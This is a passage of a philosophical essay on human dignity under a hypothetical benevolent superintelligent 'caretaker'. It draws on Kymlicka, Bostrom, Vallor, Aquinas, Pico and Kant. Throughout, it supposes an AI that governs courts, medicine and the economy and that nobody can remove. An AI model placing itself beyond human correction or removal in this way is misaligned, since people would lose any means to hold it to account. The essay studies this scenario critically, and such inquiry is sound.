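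The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka thinks it is a mistake to base dignity on human superiority, even if nothing superior to us ever appears. According to his *Human Rights without Human Supremacism* (2018), early defenders of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights appealed to humanity's superiority over animals. Later defenders appealed to vulnerability and the experience of living in a body, which humans share with animals. More recently, theorists of dignity have revived the claim of superiority. Kymlicka calls this philosophically suspect and politically self-defeating.

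Kateb's view faces the same philosophical problem as Waldron's account of dignity as rank. Any ability advanced enough to place humans above all animals is one that some humans lack, including babies and people with profound disabilities. Kateb says that severely disabled people remain human in the most important respect, but he then seems to rely on their membership of the species, although he started from what its members can do.

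Kymlicka's political argument draws on psychological research by Kimberly Costello and Gordon Hodson, who found that people who believe in a wide gap between humans and animals are more likely to see immigrants as less than fully human. In an experiment, reading about how animals resemble humans made people's views of immigrants more favourable. A few studies cannot show that belief in human superiority generally leads to prejudice, but they count against the hope that placing humanity high above the animals will prevent any human being from being seen as less than fully human.

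Rights that protect vulnerable, feeling individuals would survive the arrival of a superior mind, because it could still hurt us. They also protect many animals, which Kymlicka welcomes, and Swiss law already protects animals' dignity. Vulnerability alone gives less reason to object to a ruler who keeps everyone safe. But Kymlicka doesn't think safety is all that matters. In *Zoopolis* (2011), he and Sue Donaldson argue that domesticated animals should count as citizens, and that people should work out what these animals want and take it into account. A caretaker that treated us this well would at least have to let our wishes affect how it governed.

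### Dignity as a quality

Bostrom weakens the link between dignity and being highest in a different way. He distinguishes *human dignity*, the basis of the full moral status that people are usually thought to share equally, from *dignity as a quality*, an excellence that some have more of than others. He takes his account of the quality from the Hungarian-born philosopher Aurel Kolnai, who associated it with composure, a distance that keeps out corrupting influences, and quiet self-assertion, and who found a good deal of it in cats.

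A superior mind could be calmer and harder to corrupt than any human, and so have more of this quality than we do. Kolnai thought that our experience of the quality presupposes a sense of superior and inferior, so we might well look up to such a mind. But it wouldn't follow that the mind had a higher moral status. Bostrom uses Gandhi as an example of someone who earns esteem, or appraisal respect, for his magnanimity. Human dignity calls for recognition respect, which we owe equally to people who have never done anything magnanimous, so Gandhi's character would not have entitled him to an extra vote.

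Bostrom also considers what would happen if posthumans or intelligent machines surpassed human genius in every way. Becoming "the second-most advanced species on the planet" sounds like a demotion, he says, and our rank would fall if cognitive ability decided it. Our dignity as a quality is a separate question, and he suggests that it might even rise, since we would belong to a "Club of Tellurian Life" with some extremely illustrious members.

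The suggestion shows a weakness in the idea of stature. People who will never do any physics can share in Einstein's distinction only because someone has defined a group that includes both him and them. Kateb defines that group as the human species. If we defined it as all intelligent life on earth, we would share the credit for the superior mind's achievements too.

Bostrom thinks people now at the top of their fields might lose some dignity. If being the best mathematician alive carries a special dignity, it would pass to whoever took over that position. Most people have never had this kind of dignity, so nothing would change for them.

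Life under the caretaker might also affect the quality by making people too adaptable. Kolnai regarded unresisting adaptability as a typical opposite of dignity, and Bostrom worries about people altering their emotions until they are content with whatever they find. Someone who adjusted so well to the caretaker that they could no longer imagine minding it would have lost a good deal of dignity in this sense, while someone who calmly went on objecting would have plenty. But Bostrom also asks how much dignity there is in watching television for four or five hours a day, and remarks that we may have more dignity to gain than to lose.

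Bostrom's distinction doesn't by itself protect human dignity from a superior mind, because he leaves open what human dignity consists in. If dignity rested on being the highest species, a superior mind would still endanger it. The distinction helps only people who have found another basis for human dignity.

### Outperforming people, and answering for oneself

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor denies that a machine would be above us merely because it outperformed us. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website defined superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor objects that this definition treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks. Colossus, the British wartime computer, broke a code faster than people could, and cheetahs outrun us, but we don't call cheetahs superhuman. Superman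 is superhuman, she argues, because he also loves, grieves and doubts more deeply than we do.

She describes AI systems as "dark inside", with no feelings and no sense of their place in the world. Some of what she says about their abilities applies to the chatbots of 2023 and is now out of date. But later improvements don't refute her main point, because she already assumes that machines could outperform us and denies only that this makes them more than human.

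Her argument depends on the machine having no inner life. If a mind exceeded us in every intellectual capacity and also felt love and grief more deeply than we do, it would be superhuman by her own definition. She would then have to concede that it was superior or explain why its superiority didn't matter. Her argument also does little to address the caretaker's power. A caretaker with no feelings might not be higher than us in any sense Vallor cares about, but people still couldn't remove it, and some might find it worse to be ruled by something that had no inner life.

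*Dignity as Answerability*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, gives up the claim to human superiority. It starts from the view that AI now matches or exceeds people in behaviour that looks like intelligence, self-control and norm-following, in the settings where institutions measure these things. On this account, AI lacks a self whose identity is bound up with its norms. Having such a self makes people rigid and has contributed to atrocities, but it is also why we can hold them responsible. The paper calls dignity "a position to occupy, not a property to claim", and concludes that it is the burden of being answerable.

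This kind of dignity does not depend on how one compares with others. A surgeon who has to answer to her patients is no less answerable because a better surgeon works in the same hospital. If a superior mind had a self of the required kind, it would be answerable too, and humans would not lose any dignity as a result.

But people can lose a position. If the caretaker makes all the important decisions in medicine, the economy and the courts, the surgeon has much less to answer for, however well it treats her. The paper also describes an arrangement that it says institutions already favour, in which AI does the work and people take the blame. A doctor who has to sign whatever the caretaker decides would be nominally answerable for decisions she didn't make, and there seems to be little dignity in that. People would still have to answer for how they treated their families and neighbours.

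## Dignity as a middle rank beneath God and the angels

Kateb defends human dignity on the assumption that there are no other minds we can reach. For many centuries Jewish, Christian and Muslim writers assumed the opposite. They believed God and the angels knew far more than people did and took a close interest in them, and still thought human beings had a high dignity. So people can believe in much greater minds without thinking less of humanity. Whether this would reassure anyone living under the caretaker depends on why these writers thought the human place was secure, and most of them thought God had assigned it.

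### A little lower than the angels

The great chain of being, which places humans above beasts, plants and stones, continues upwards through the angels to God. Dignity here is plainly a rank, but it belongs to a whole kind of being. Waldron points out that members of the same rank in the chain are often equal, so this hierarchy helped people argue for human equality. A duke and a peasant, for example, differ in social rank but share the same place between the beasts and the angels.

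In Psalm 8, the psalmist looks at the moon and stars and wonders why God cares about human beings. Yet God has made them "a little lower than the angels" (King James Version), crowned them with glory and honour, and put sheep, oxen, birds and fish under their feet. The Hebrew word translated as "angels" can also mean God or gods. On any of these readings, the psalmist treats a place just beneath a greater being as an honour and sees nothing humiliating in God's care.

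The purpose of the care matters, though, since a farmer is also mindful of his pigs. In the psalm, God also gives people something to rule, and the angels don't take over that task, whereas the caretaker would have taken over much of it. People who base their dignity on Psalm 8 could therefore accept a mind above them and still object to its taking over that task.

### God's image in angels and in people

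The other main biblical basis for human dignity is the statement in Genesis that God made humans in his image. If the image consists in having a mind, better minds ought to have more of it. The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas accepted this in *Question 93. The end or term of the production of man* (New Advent), part of his *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that only beings with an intellect bear God's image, and that angels bear it more than humans do because their intellect is more perfect.

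Aquinas ranked the angels above humans, though he granted that humans are more like God than angels are in some ways. One human being comes from another, as in Christian belief God the Son comes from God the Father, and the soul is present in every part of the body, as God is present throughout the world. But Aquinas argued that these likenesses count only because humans also have an intellect, since otherwise even animals would be in God's image. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to rank humans above a superior mind on the grounds that it would lack our bodies or our childhoods.

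Aquinas thought that people bear the image of God even though they rank below the angels. At its most basic, the image is a natural aptitude for understanding and loving God, which everyone has because it belongs to the nature of the mind. Good people also have the image in a further way, because with God's grace they actually know and love him, and the blessed in heaven do so perfectly. An objector to ranking the angels higher cites Augustine's remark that nothing is more akin to God than man. Aquinas replies that fire is the most subtle of bodies even though one kind of fire is more subtle than another. Similarly, beings with minds are closer to God than anything else is, and humans belong to that group even though angels are closer still.

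This partly answers the worry that Locke's argument for equality gives no protection against a being with much greater faculties. For Aquinas, any being with a mind belongs to the top class, and a better mind raises its place within that class. A superior mind that truly understood things might be more in God's image than we are. Aquinas would have denied that a machine could understand, because he thought the intellect is immaterial and God creates each human soul directly. But humans would keep their aptitude even if he was wrong about machines.

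Basing dignity on the intellect has its own difficulties. The theologian Mary McClintock Fulkerson, whose proposal *When Time Is of the Essence* discusses, would rather say only what God's image is not, since positive definitions risk leaving some people out. Aquinas, for example, gave the whole human species a high rank but still ranked men above women within it. He held that both have the image in its main, intellectual sense, but that only men have it in a secondary sense, because he took man to be the beginning and end of woman, as God is of every creature.

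### Having a guardian

In New Advent's *Question 113. The guardianship of the good angels*, Aquinas considers an objection that people under the caretaker might well make. The objection is that guardians are for children and the sick, who can't look after themselves, while adults have free will and a natural knowledge of right and wrong, so they don't need an angel to guard them. Aquinas replies that adults do need one, because their passions weaken their attachment to what is good and they often go wrong when they apply general principles to a particular case.

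Yet Aquinas also quotes Jerome, the translator of the Latin Bible, who wrote "Great is the dignity of souls" because each one has an angel to guard it from birth. He explains how protection that people need because of their weakness can also be an honour. Individual animals die and only their species lasts, so God's providence attends mainly to the species. A human soul lasts for ever, so providence treats each person as it treats a whole species of perishable things. An angel guards each person, just as an angel probably presides over each species.

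The soul's worth therefore comes first and the guard is a sign of it, much as a president's bodyguards are a sign of the office and don't confer it. But Aquinas adds that guarding a single person seems to be the least of the angels' duties and falls to their lowest order.

The angels do this job very differently from the caretaker. They hold off demons, but they influence people's choices only by invisibly enlightening them about what is right, and people can ignore them. Aquinas considers the objection that angels must be negligent if they could save sinners by appearing to them or working miracles but don't. He replies that the sinners are to blame. A guardian angel never abandons anyone entirely, but it doesn't prevent every misfortune or even every sin. An adviser who could only prompt people, and who let them make serious mistakes, would be more like these angels than a ruler who controls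 the courts would be.

For Aquinas, the guardianship also ends at death. He compares life to a dangerous road on which travellers need a guard. In heaven the person will have an angel "to reign with him", more like a colleague than a guard, and in hell a demon to punish him. Aquinas also cites the New Testament's description of angels as sent to minister to those who will inherit salvation, which makes the guarded person sound like the heir to a great house and the angel like his tutor. People under the caretaker never receive an inheritance, and nobody is preparing them for one.

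For Aquinas, angels serve us but are also our superiors. He says that Christ had angels who ministered to him as his inferiors but no guardian angel, because a guardian would have been his superior. The Catholic Treasury Network paraphrases Aquinas as saying that the higher angels try to give the lower ones all their knowledge but remain superior, because the lower angels can't take it all in, just as young pupils can't take in everything their teacher knows. On this view, a superior mind could stay superior forever without injuring the people it had once looked after, but Aquinas leaves no room for a fellow creature to remain their guardian forever.

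A less attractive feature of these angels is that they don't grieve when the people they guard suffer or sin, because they are perfectly happy and want whatever divine justice ordains or permits. Aquinas compares them to a sailor who throws his cargo overboard to save his life, which he would not want to do in general but does want to do in the circumstances. A caretaker might be just as untroubled by the deaths that its best policy failed to prevent. Aquinas could defend the angels' calm because he believed that the justice they served was perfect, whereas the caretaker's policy might only be the best one available.

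### Iblis and the better material

In the Qur'an, God tells the angels that he will place a deputy on earth. They ask whether he will put someone there who will cause corruption and shed blood, when they already praise him. God replies that he knows what they do not. He teaches Adam the names of all things, then asks the angels for the names. When they can't give them, he has Adam recite them. God then orders the angels to bow down to Adam. They all obey except Iblis, the Satan of the Qur'an, who says he is better than Adam because God made him from fire and Adam from clay.

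Iblis claims to outrank Adam because he was made from fire and Adam from clay. He is wrong because rank is for God to assign, whether or not fire is better than clay, a question God does not argue. A superior mind could make the same kind of argument from its speed and memory, and readers of the Qur'an would recognise it as pride.

The story suggests two explanations of Adam's honour. If the angels bowed because Adam knew names that they did not, a caretaker that knew more than any human could claim the same honour. If they bowed because God commanded it, the caretaker's greater knowledge would not affect Adam's honour. God taught Adam the names himself, so Adam could hardly take credit for knowing them, which favours the second explanation. In another verse God says that he has preferred the children of Adam to many of those he created. He does not say all, and Muslim theologians have argued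 about whether the best humans rank above the angels.

Kant thought that kneeling, even to honour heavenly things, was contrary to human dignity. In this story, however, the angels bow to Adam. They don't have to pretend that he is stronger than they are, because they are accepting an order that neither they nor he made.

### Pico's creature without a fixed place

Giovanni Pico della Mirandola, an Italian nobleman, wrote his *Oration* in 1486 to open a public debate in Rome, which the Pope then prevented. Pico begins by saying that the usual reasons for admiring human beings don't satisfy him. Earlier writers had praised man as the link between higher and lower creatures, and as only a little lower than the angels. Pico asks why, in that case, we shouldn't admire the angels more, a question that anyone who bases dignity on a middle rank needs to answer.

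His own answer is that humans have no fixed rank. In his version of the creation, God had already filled every place in the world before he made Adam, so he told Adam to choose a place for himself. People who merely grow and feed become like plants, those who live for their senses become like beasts, and those who live by the intellect become angels and sons of God. The angels have no such choice, because their nature was fixed at the beginning or soon after.

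On Pico's account, a superior mind can't push humanity down a place, because humanity never had a fixed one. People sink only through the way they live. The superior mind's care might still harm them if those who never had to decide anything important came to live like the people Pico calls plants.

In *Magic and the Dignity of Man* (2019), the historian of philosophy Brian Copenhaver doubts that Pico's speech is about human dignity. Editors added the title "On the Dignity of Man" after Pico's death, and Copenhaver thinks that modern readers, influenced by Kant, found in the speech a celebration of human freedom and worth that Pico never intended. On his reading, Pico saw little value in remaining human and recommended a strict training in philosophy, magic and Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition, so that people could live like angels and finally leave the body behind in union with God.

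Pico could say that the freedom to be what one wills is valuable because it allows people to rise towards God. Some modern philosophers have kept this idea of freedom without its religious purpose. Waldron observes that James Griffin, for example, takes the idea from Pico but drops most of the theology. Griffin therefore has to find the value of this freedom in the life of someone who stays human, and then say how much of that value would be left if the caretaker made the large decisions and left people the small ones.

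### Leo XIV on dignity and faster machines

Recent Catholic teaching emphasises a dignity that does not depend on how humans compare with other creatures. John Paul II, whom Waldron quotes, based humanity's "sublime dignity" on people's bond with their creator and linked it to their destiny of knowing and loving God. *Dignitas Infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, distinguishes four senses of the word. Ontological dignity belongs to people simply because they exist and God wills, creates and loves them. Moral dignity depends on how they use their freedom, and social dignity on the conditions they live in. People lack existential dignity when illness or addiction, for example, makes it hard for them to live with peace, joy or hope, even if their material needs are met.

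Pope Leo XIV also distinguishes four senses of dignity in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Church teaching). He says that nobody can lose the ontological kind. He presented the letter on 25 May 2026, according to CNS's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*. Cardinal Víctor Manuel Fernández, who heads the doctrinal office, said at the presentation that every human being "possesses infinite dignity".

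Under the caretaker, people would keep their ontological dignity. Their social dignity might well improve, because a well-meaning ruler of the economy would make sure nobody went hungry. Their moral dignity would depend on how they behaved, and so partly on how much the caretaker left for them to decide. Anyone who had every comfort but no hope of doing anything that mattered could lose their existential dignity.

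The word "infinite" fits awkwardly with a middle rank, because if human dignity has no limit, it is hard to see how angels could have more of it. The most natural answer is that angels are more perfect, as Aquinas thought, but that a person's worth isn't an amount. Catholic teaching would then include both a rank for the species and an inner worth for each person, and a superior mind could affect only the rank.

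Leo accepts that AI systems often surpass human intelligence in speed. The mathematician Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, quotes him as saying that such systems "do not understand what they produce". According to CNS, Fernández said one of the letter's central arguments is that AI cannot replicate humanity's capacity to suffer, grow and love. A future mind might prove some of these claims wrong, but Leo doesn't need them to defend ontological dignity, which people would have even if a machine loved better than they did.

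Leo also denies that technical power confers a right to govern, which is a direct objection to a caretaker that rules because it can. In another sentence Gamburd quotes, Leo says that making AI more moral is not enough "if that morality is determined by a few". So the caretaker's good intentions would not satisfy him if a handful of engineers had chosen them. This objection would not apply if everyone had helped decide the caretaker's values, but people would still be unable to remove the caretaker.

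### Who commissions a guardian

The Greek word behind "angel" means messenger, and Church Life Journal's *What Angels Can Teach Us About Being Human* stresses that angels are not small gods. They care about humans because they want to do God's will and God cares about humans. God gave angels their authority and humans their rank, so an angel that treated people as worthless would be rebelling against the order that made it their guardian.

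An AI system has no commission of this kind, because people make it. Its makers could tell a superior mind to honour human beings, but nobody could enforce the instruction once nobody could remove that mind. The angels, by contrast, answer to God. Aquinas discusses an old comment that God brings the angels to judgment over whether people fell through the angels' negligence or through their own fault, though he thought the angels would appear as witnesses rather than defendants.

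A believer might reply that God could work through a machine as he works through other things. Paul told the Christians in Rome that God had ordained the existing powers, and kings later relied on this. The caretaker's supporters could likewise claim that God had ordained it. But if power proved a divine commission, every conqueror would have one, so they would need evidence besides the caretaker's success.

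People who don't believe in God cannot appeal to a divine commission. For them, the religious history shows that people can believe in superior minds and still be confident of human dignity, but it doesn't show that the confidence was justified. It is also imperfect evidence of how people would feel under the caretaker, because medieval Christians didn't lose jobs to angels or have to argue cases before them.

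### A judge who can be petitioned

Gamburd contrasts divine and machine authority in another way. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations of fluid flow. About ten thousand software agents had produced it in 88 hours and a proof-checking program had certified it, but as far as was publicly known, no human had read all 166 pages. Writing after the announcement, Gamburd fears that mathematicians will come to accept proofs that nobody *could* understand, much as medieval laypeople accepted articles of faith.

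Gamburd takes the phrase "a Middle Ages in reverse" from the art historian Erwin Panofsky. The medieval God was above all a judge. People presumed that he had reasons, however inscrutable he was, and that they could petition him for them. Gamburd thinks a machine has no reasons to give and can only dictate. Panofsky also noted that "humanity" means a value when we compare ourselves with something less than human, and a limitation when we compare ourselves with something more. Gamburd uses the term "subhuman superintelligence" for a machine that lacks the value but exceeds the limits.

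His subject is authority over what mathematicians believe, and the contrast only partly fits a ruler. A well-meaning superior mind that runs the courts may have excellent reasons and be glad to explain them, and the people in its care are free to ask. The contrast also slightly overstates how willing divine judges are to answer challenges. Abraham bargained God down from fifty righteous people to ten before the destruction of Sodom, and the angels in the Qur'an got an answer of sorts when they questioned the creation of Adam. But when Job demanded an explanation of his sufferings, God instead asked him where he had been when the earth was founded.

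Gamburd's comparison of a promissory note with an article of faith is more useful here. Mathematicians accept many results they haven't checked, but anyone with the training could ask for the proof and follow it. People could trust the caretaker's judgments in the same way as long as somebody could follow its reasons. If the reasons were too long or too strange for anyone to work through in a lifetime, a petitioner would have to take the answer on faith. Medieval Christians took a good deal on faith too, but Paul had told them they would one day know fully what they now knew in part. People under the caretaker would have no reason to expect that.

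## Kant on worth beyond price and elevated position

Aquinas and Pico thought that God had given human beings and angels their places. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant looked for a worth that nobody assigns, not even God. His *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) holds that everyone, even the highest being, must judge human beings by what makes up their absolute worth, regardless of how they stand in relation to other things. But Kant also wrote about the dignity of monarchs, nobles and citizens, and scholars disagree about how much of his account of human dignity is about rank.

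### Price and dignity

Kant imagines a "realm of ends", an ideal community of rational beings who all live under laws that each of them could have made. Everything in it has either a price or a dignity. A thing has a price if something else can take its place as an equivalent. Whatever serves people's needs, including skill and hard work, has a market price. What people enjoy without needing it, such as wit or a lively imagination, has an "affective price". A thing has dignity if it is above all price and nothing could replace it. Only morality, and humanity so far as it is capable of morality, has dignity. Kant's examples of morality are keeping promises faithfully and helping others on principle.

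Kant singles out morality because he thinks rational beings can work out its rules for themselves. Suppose a man wants to borrow money and promises to repay it, knowing that he can't. He can ask himself what would happen if everybody did the same. Nobody would believe such promises, and he wouldn't get his loan, so he can't will his own rule as a law for everyone. He can work this out without anyone ordering or bribing him to. Kant calls this power to give oneself universal laws autonomy, and he bases the dignity of every rational being on it. Things have prices because somebody wants or needs them, but a rational being is not just another object of those wants, because it can decide which of them anyone may act on.

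None of this is proportional to intelligence. The borrower needs enough reason to see what his rule would mean if everybody followed it. Greater intelligence might help him see this faster, or it might help him lie better. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, an older translation of the same book, Kant says that intelligence and wit are good in many respects but can become "extremely bad and mischievous", depending on the will that uses them.

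In the caretaker case, the superior mind's medical ability therefore has a market price, as a human surgeon's does. If the mind performs surgery better and more cheaply, it can replace the surgeon in her job, and her skill will sell for very little. The same could happen to everybody's skills. For Kant, the mind would still not have replaced her as a person. This may not console someone whose self-respect came mostly from being good at her job, but Kant never said that people's feelings about themselves always match their worth.

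The capacity for morality is the kind of threshold that Locke's argument for human equality seemed to require. Like other thresholds, it raises a problem about human beings who never reach it.

It is less clear whether a *morally* better mind would have more dignity than we do. Kant says that God would judge the worth of rational beings by their selfless conduct, and he sees a certain dignity in someone who fulfils all their duties, which some people come closer to doing than others. But he also says that the nature of rational beings marks them out as ends in themselves, and this must be true of a scoundrel as well. These remarks fit together most naturally if we distinguish the dignity that comes with the capacity to act morally from the dignity people earn by using it well. A superior mind that never cheated anyone could surpass us in the earned kind. It would deserve our admiration, as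 Gandhi did, but this would not give it any extra authority.

### Whether "dignity" is the right word

Waldron doubts the conventional translation of Kant's *Würde* as "dignity", since the word is closer to "worth". Being beyond price concerns how valuable something is, whereas dignity, in Waldron's view, is a status, which calls for deference and not just treasuring. Even if people hold that status because of their worth, he thinks the two words differ in meaning.

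Kant says that the basis of human worth commands respect. Waldron replies that this is respect for something inside a person and not exactly for the person. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant describes respect as a kind of awe that people feel when they notice that the moral law overrides their desires and conceit. Someone could feel this awe at their own sense of duty without owing their neighbour anything. Waldron does not dispute Kant's view that people may not be traded off against each other, but he objects to lawyers who assume that "dignity" in a legal text must mean this.

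The difference matters under a caretaker, which could treasure people as a museum treasures its paintings and never consult them.

The philosopher Ralf Bader agrees that a priceless value is the wrong thing to look for, but he thinks Kant wasn't looking for it. In *The dignity of humanity*, he argues that for Kant, good things are states of affairs that somebody should bring about, such as a person's being happy. A person already exists and is not something to bring about. So by dignity Kant means a moral status that others have to respect. If Bader is right, Waldron's criticism applies to many of Kant's followers but not to Kant.

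Two of Bader's arguments are especially relevant to a ruler who means well. First, Bader argues that if dignity were an infinite value, it would be wrong to sacrifice a person for money, but the dignity of two people could still outweigh the dignity of one. Bader quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who observed that Kant would then have told us to minimise the use of people merely as means, but he told us never to use them that way. The second argument is that if we had to promote the value of humanity, we would have to help at every opportunity, even when nobody was in need. Kant's duty to help is limited to people in need, and it leaves the helper some latitude.

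A caretaker that treated dignity as a quantity to increase could thus violate a few people for the sake of many, and it would never have a reason to leave anyone alone. If it treated dignity as a status, it could not make that trade, and it would have a reason to leave people alone. Kant's account of helping adds another limit, because he says that other people's ends must, as far as possible, become one's own. He thinks people cannot know for certain what will make them happy, since that would take omniscience. A superior mind might come much closer, and might know that a woman would enjoy another career more than the one she had chosen. It ought still to help with the career she chose rather than steer her into the other, though it could tell her about it.

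On Bader's reading, having dignity means belonging to the group that any moral rule must be able to cover. A superior mind could not leave people out when it tested its principles, or make an exception for itself. This protects people, but perhaps not decisively. The superior mind might sincerely accept the rule "The most capable should govern, and nobody should be able to remove them" for itself if a still more capable mind came along. Those it governed would have to ask whether they could accept a rule that left them no remedy if the governor was wrong.

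### Raised above what?

In *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, Oliver Sensen (2009) argues that most modern readers have misunderstood Kant. They rely on a few passages in the *Groundwork* and credit him with the idea that all human beings possess an absolute inner value. Sensen thinks that Kant's remarks on dignity, taken together, show that to have dignity is to be raised above something, and that what this is and why depend on the context. A monarch has dignity because he ranks above his subjects, and humanity has it because freedom gives it a prerogative over the rest of nature. On Sensen's reading, the passage about price means that morality is raised above everything else that can move the will, because it is the only thing we should value unconditionally. He considers this idea of dignity essentially Stoic.

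So the best-known statement of dignity as inner worth would be about elevation. The obvious objection is that Kant uses the phrase "inner worth". Baiasu, in *Dignity, Law and Value*, explains how Sensen's 2011 book answers this. If our duties rested on a value, we would need some way to detect it. Our senses don't detect values. Feelings might, but they vary from person to person and can't support a law that binds everyone. We would also need a further reason to act on a value outside us. Sensen concludes that, for Kant, calling something valuable means that reason commands us to value it.

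On Sensen's reading, therefore, people have dignity because we must respect them, rather than the reverse. Each person's own reason requires them to respect others, without their first having to find something precious in those others. According to Baiasu, Sensen also examines attempts by Christine Korsgaard, Allen Wood and other recent interpreters to start from a value within the will, and thinks these attempts fail to show why one should respect other people. Kant is clear that we should respect all human beings, and Sensen disagrees with the usual view only about why.

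Both sides can cite Kant's text. He writes that nothing has a worth except the worth that the law determines for it, which favours Sensen. In the next sentence, he says that the lawgiving which determines all worth must itself have an unconditioned, incomparable worth. He also says that the ground of the moral law is that rational nature exists as an end in itself. Defenders of the traditional reading take the last two remarks to mean that free beings have an absolute worth to begin with. They add that elevation needs some measure of value. Just as one person can't be taller than another without having a height, freedom can't raise us above animals unless it is worth something.

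Sensen answers the remark about ends in themselves by reading it as a plain description. On his view, to be an end in itself is to be free, in the sense that outside causes don't completely determine what one does. Baiasu objects that people are also free when they act wickedly, so we can't tell from freedom alone which law is the moral one. If we can tell from the idea of an end in itself, then that idea already has moral content, which Sensen's description leaves out. Baiasu suggests that the moral law and moral goodness depend on each other, much as one can't explain what a parent is without mentioning a child. We could start from either, and Kant sometimes starts from goodness. This seems a fair correction, and Baiasu keeps most of Sensen's conclusions.

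The dispute matters less to people under the caretaker than one might expect. If their dignity is an absolute worth, a wise mind ought to recognise it. If their dignity rests on a command of reason to respect them, the mind ought to find that command in its own reason. On either view, their dignity does not depend on their being the most capable beings.

Even if dignity is purely a matter of elevation, human beings would keep theirs if a wiser mind appeared. Freedom raises them above unfree nature, and they would still be free and nature still wouldn't be. Sensen's account also allows other comparisons. If a monarch's dignity consists in ranking above his subjects, a caretaker that governs everybody has that kind of dignity and the people beneath it don't. But this is the dignity of an office, while the dignity of humanity rests on the comparison with unfree nature.

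Kant's account also allows for a superior mind that would rank below us. In lectures from 1784, he said that having reason would not by itself make a being an end in itself. Without freedom, reason would only produce what instinct produces in animals. A system that calculated brilliantly but only followed the drives its makers had given it would have a price, perhaps a very high one, but no dignity. People governed by such a system would not lose any dignity, but they would have another reason to complain, because something of lower standing would be giving them orders.

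Sensen thinks that in the tradition Kant inherited, dignity gave people duties, mainly towards themselves, but not rights. Another objection to this history is that it leaves out Samuel Pufendorf, the seventeenth-century German theorist of natural law. Pufendorf ranked human beings above the animals, as the tradition did, but he drew from this a duty to treat everybody else as an equal. He noticed that people who are rudely insulted say they are no dog, but as much a man as the person insulting them. He also contrasted the price of things with the esteem due to persons, which may have influenced Kant's own contrast. If dignity can support a claim on other people, it matters what human beings can claim from a superior mind.

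### Servility and equal footing

In *The Metaphysics of Morals*, a later work which Waldron quotes, Kant sounds much more like a theorist of rank. He calls nobility a dignity that makes its holders members of a higher estate even if they have done nothing to earn it. He also says that nobody can be without any dignity, because everyone has at least the dignity of a citizen. Waldron readily agrees with Kant here. But people have a citizen's dignity as members of a state, so a change in how the state works might well affect it, though it could not affect a worth beyond price.

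The same book contains a passage on servility that Waldron finds priggish. Kant tells his readers to be nobody's lackey and not to let others trample on their rights with impunity. They should take on no debt without full security and accept no favours they could do without. He calls whining and crying out in pain unworthy of them. His ban on kneeling to honour heavenly objects comes from this passage, and he adds that bowing and scraping to a human being seems unworthy in any case. His reason is that people's inner worth lets them exact respect from every other rational being and measure themselves against each of them "on a footing of equality". Stephen Darwall builds a theory of respect on this idea, and Elizabeth Anderson sees in it the old code of honour extended to everyone.

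"Every other rational being" would include a superior mind, and Kant seems to have intended this. His 1786 essay *Conjectural Beginning of Human History* retells the story of the Garden of Eden. When the first human takes a sheep's fleece for clothing, he realises that he has a privilege over the animals. He also sees, less distinctly, that he may not treat another human being that way. Kant says that this makes him the equal of all rational beings, whatever their rank, in his claim to be an end and not merely a means. According to Kant, even higher beings who surpassed him beyond comparison in natural gifts would have no right to do as they pleased with him.

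A well-meaning caretaker treats people kindly and doesn't exploit them, but only because it chooses to, since nobody could stop it from doing otherwise. People in its care would find Kant's advice on servility hard to follow. They could protest if it infringed their rights, but they could not penalise it. Nearly everything they had would be a favour, including food and medicine, which they could hardly do without. If equal standing requires some power to hold the other party to account, then permanent rule of this kind offends against human dignity even when the ruler behaves perfectly.

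Kant might not have gone so far. In his political writings, he denied that subjects have a right to overthrow even an unjust ruler, but he thought they should be free to criticise the ruler in print. People in the caretaker case are in a similar position, and Kant did not regard such subjects as servile. But he also expected states to reform themselves into republics, in which the people's representatives make the laws. The caretaker's subjects could not expect this, because its rule is permanent.

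People under the caretaker would also have duties to themselves. In the *Groundwork*, Kant describes a talented man who is comfortable enough to neglect his talent and live for amusement. The caretaker could make everybody that comfortable. Kant objects partly because talents are useful for all sorts of purposes, a reason that would count for less if a superior mind could achieve the same purposes better. But Kant also says that a person who lets their abilities rust fails to further the humanity in themselves. That would be true of someone who gave up mathematics because the caretaker was better at it.

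### The holy will

Kant's own example of a superior mind is a holy will, such as God's, which always acts rightly because nothing in it pulls the other way. Kant says that no imperatives apply to such a will and that "ought" is out of place. Human beings need moral commands because they are tempted to act otherwise. The same moral law holds for both, but a holy will follows it without needing to be commanded.

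God also has a special place in the realm of ends, as its supreme head. Ordinary members make its laws and are bound by them, while the supreme head makes laws without being subject to anyone else's will and has no duties. Kant says the supreme head must be completely independent, with no needs and with unlimited power to carry out what it wills, so good principles alone are not enough to claim this place. A superior mind would not qualify, even if nobody could remove it and it looked like a supreme head to those under it, because it would run on machinery that needs power and repairs, and there would be things it could not do. Kant would have to count it as a member, with the same duties as every other member.

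Good intentions would not make a superior mind's will holy. If its makers had trained it to enjoy helping people, it would be helping from something like instinct. Kant gives inner worth only to benevolence from principle, and a liking for people might fade or lead the mind to favour some of them unfairly. It would be hard to tell from the mind's behaviour whether it helped from principle or from liking. Kant thought that no example could prove even that a human being had acted from duty alone, because a hidden fear of disgrace or some other danger might have influenced the act. Decades of governing well would likewise not prove that the mind's will was holy.

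Kant considers what would change if a supreme head actually united the realm of ends. People would have a stronger incentive to obey the moral law, but the law would gain no inner worth, and the supreme head would still have to judge people by their conduct. He also denies that morality comes from God's will. We can't perceive God's perfection directly, so we can form an idea of it only from our own concepts, above all morality. If we left morality out, we would be left with the idea of a being that wanted glory and domination and had frightening power, and a moral system founded on its will would be directly opposed to morality. Similarly, people would have to use their own moral judgment before they could call a superior mind that cared for them good. If they obeyed it only because it was strong or had been generous, they would be acting from fear or self-interest and not from a law of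 their own.

Giving oneself laws in this sense doesn't require control over hospitals or courts. People under the caretaker would still have to decide whether to keep a promise to a friend, or whether to tell the truth when a lie would be easier. If they instead asked the caretaker what to do each time and followed its advice without thinking, they would stop using the capacity on which Kant bases their dignity, although they would still have it.

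## The Stoics on a worth that slavery cannot touch

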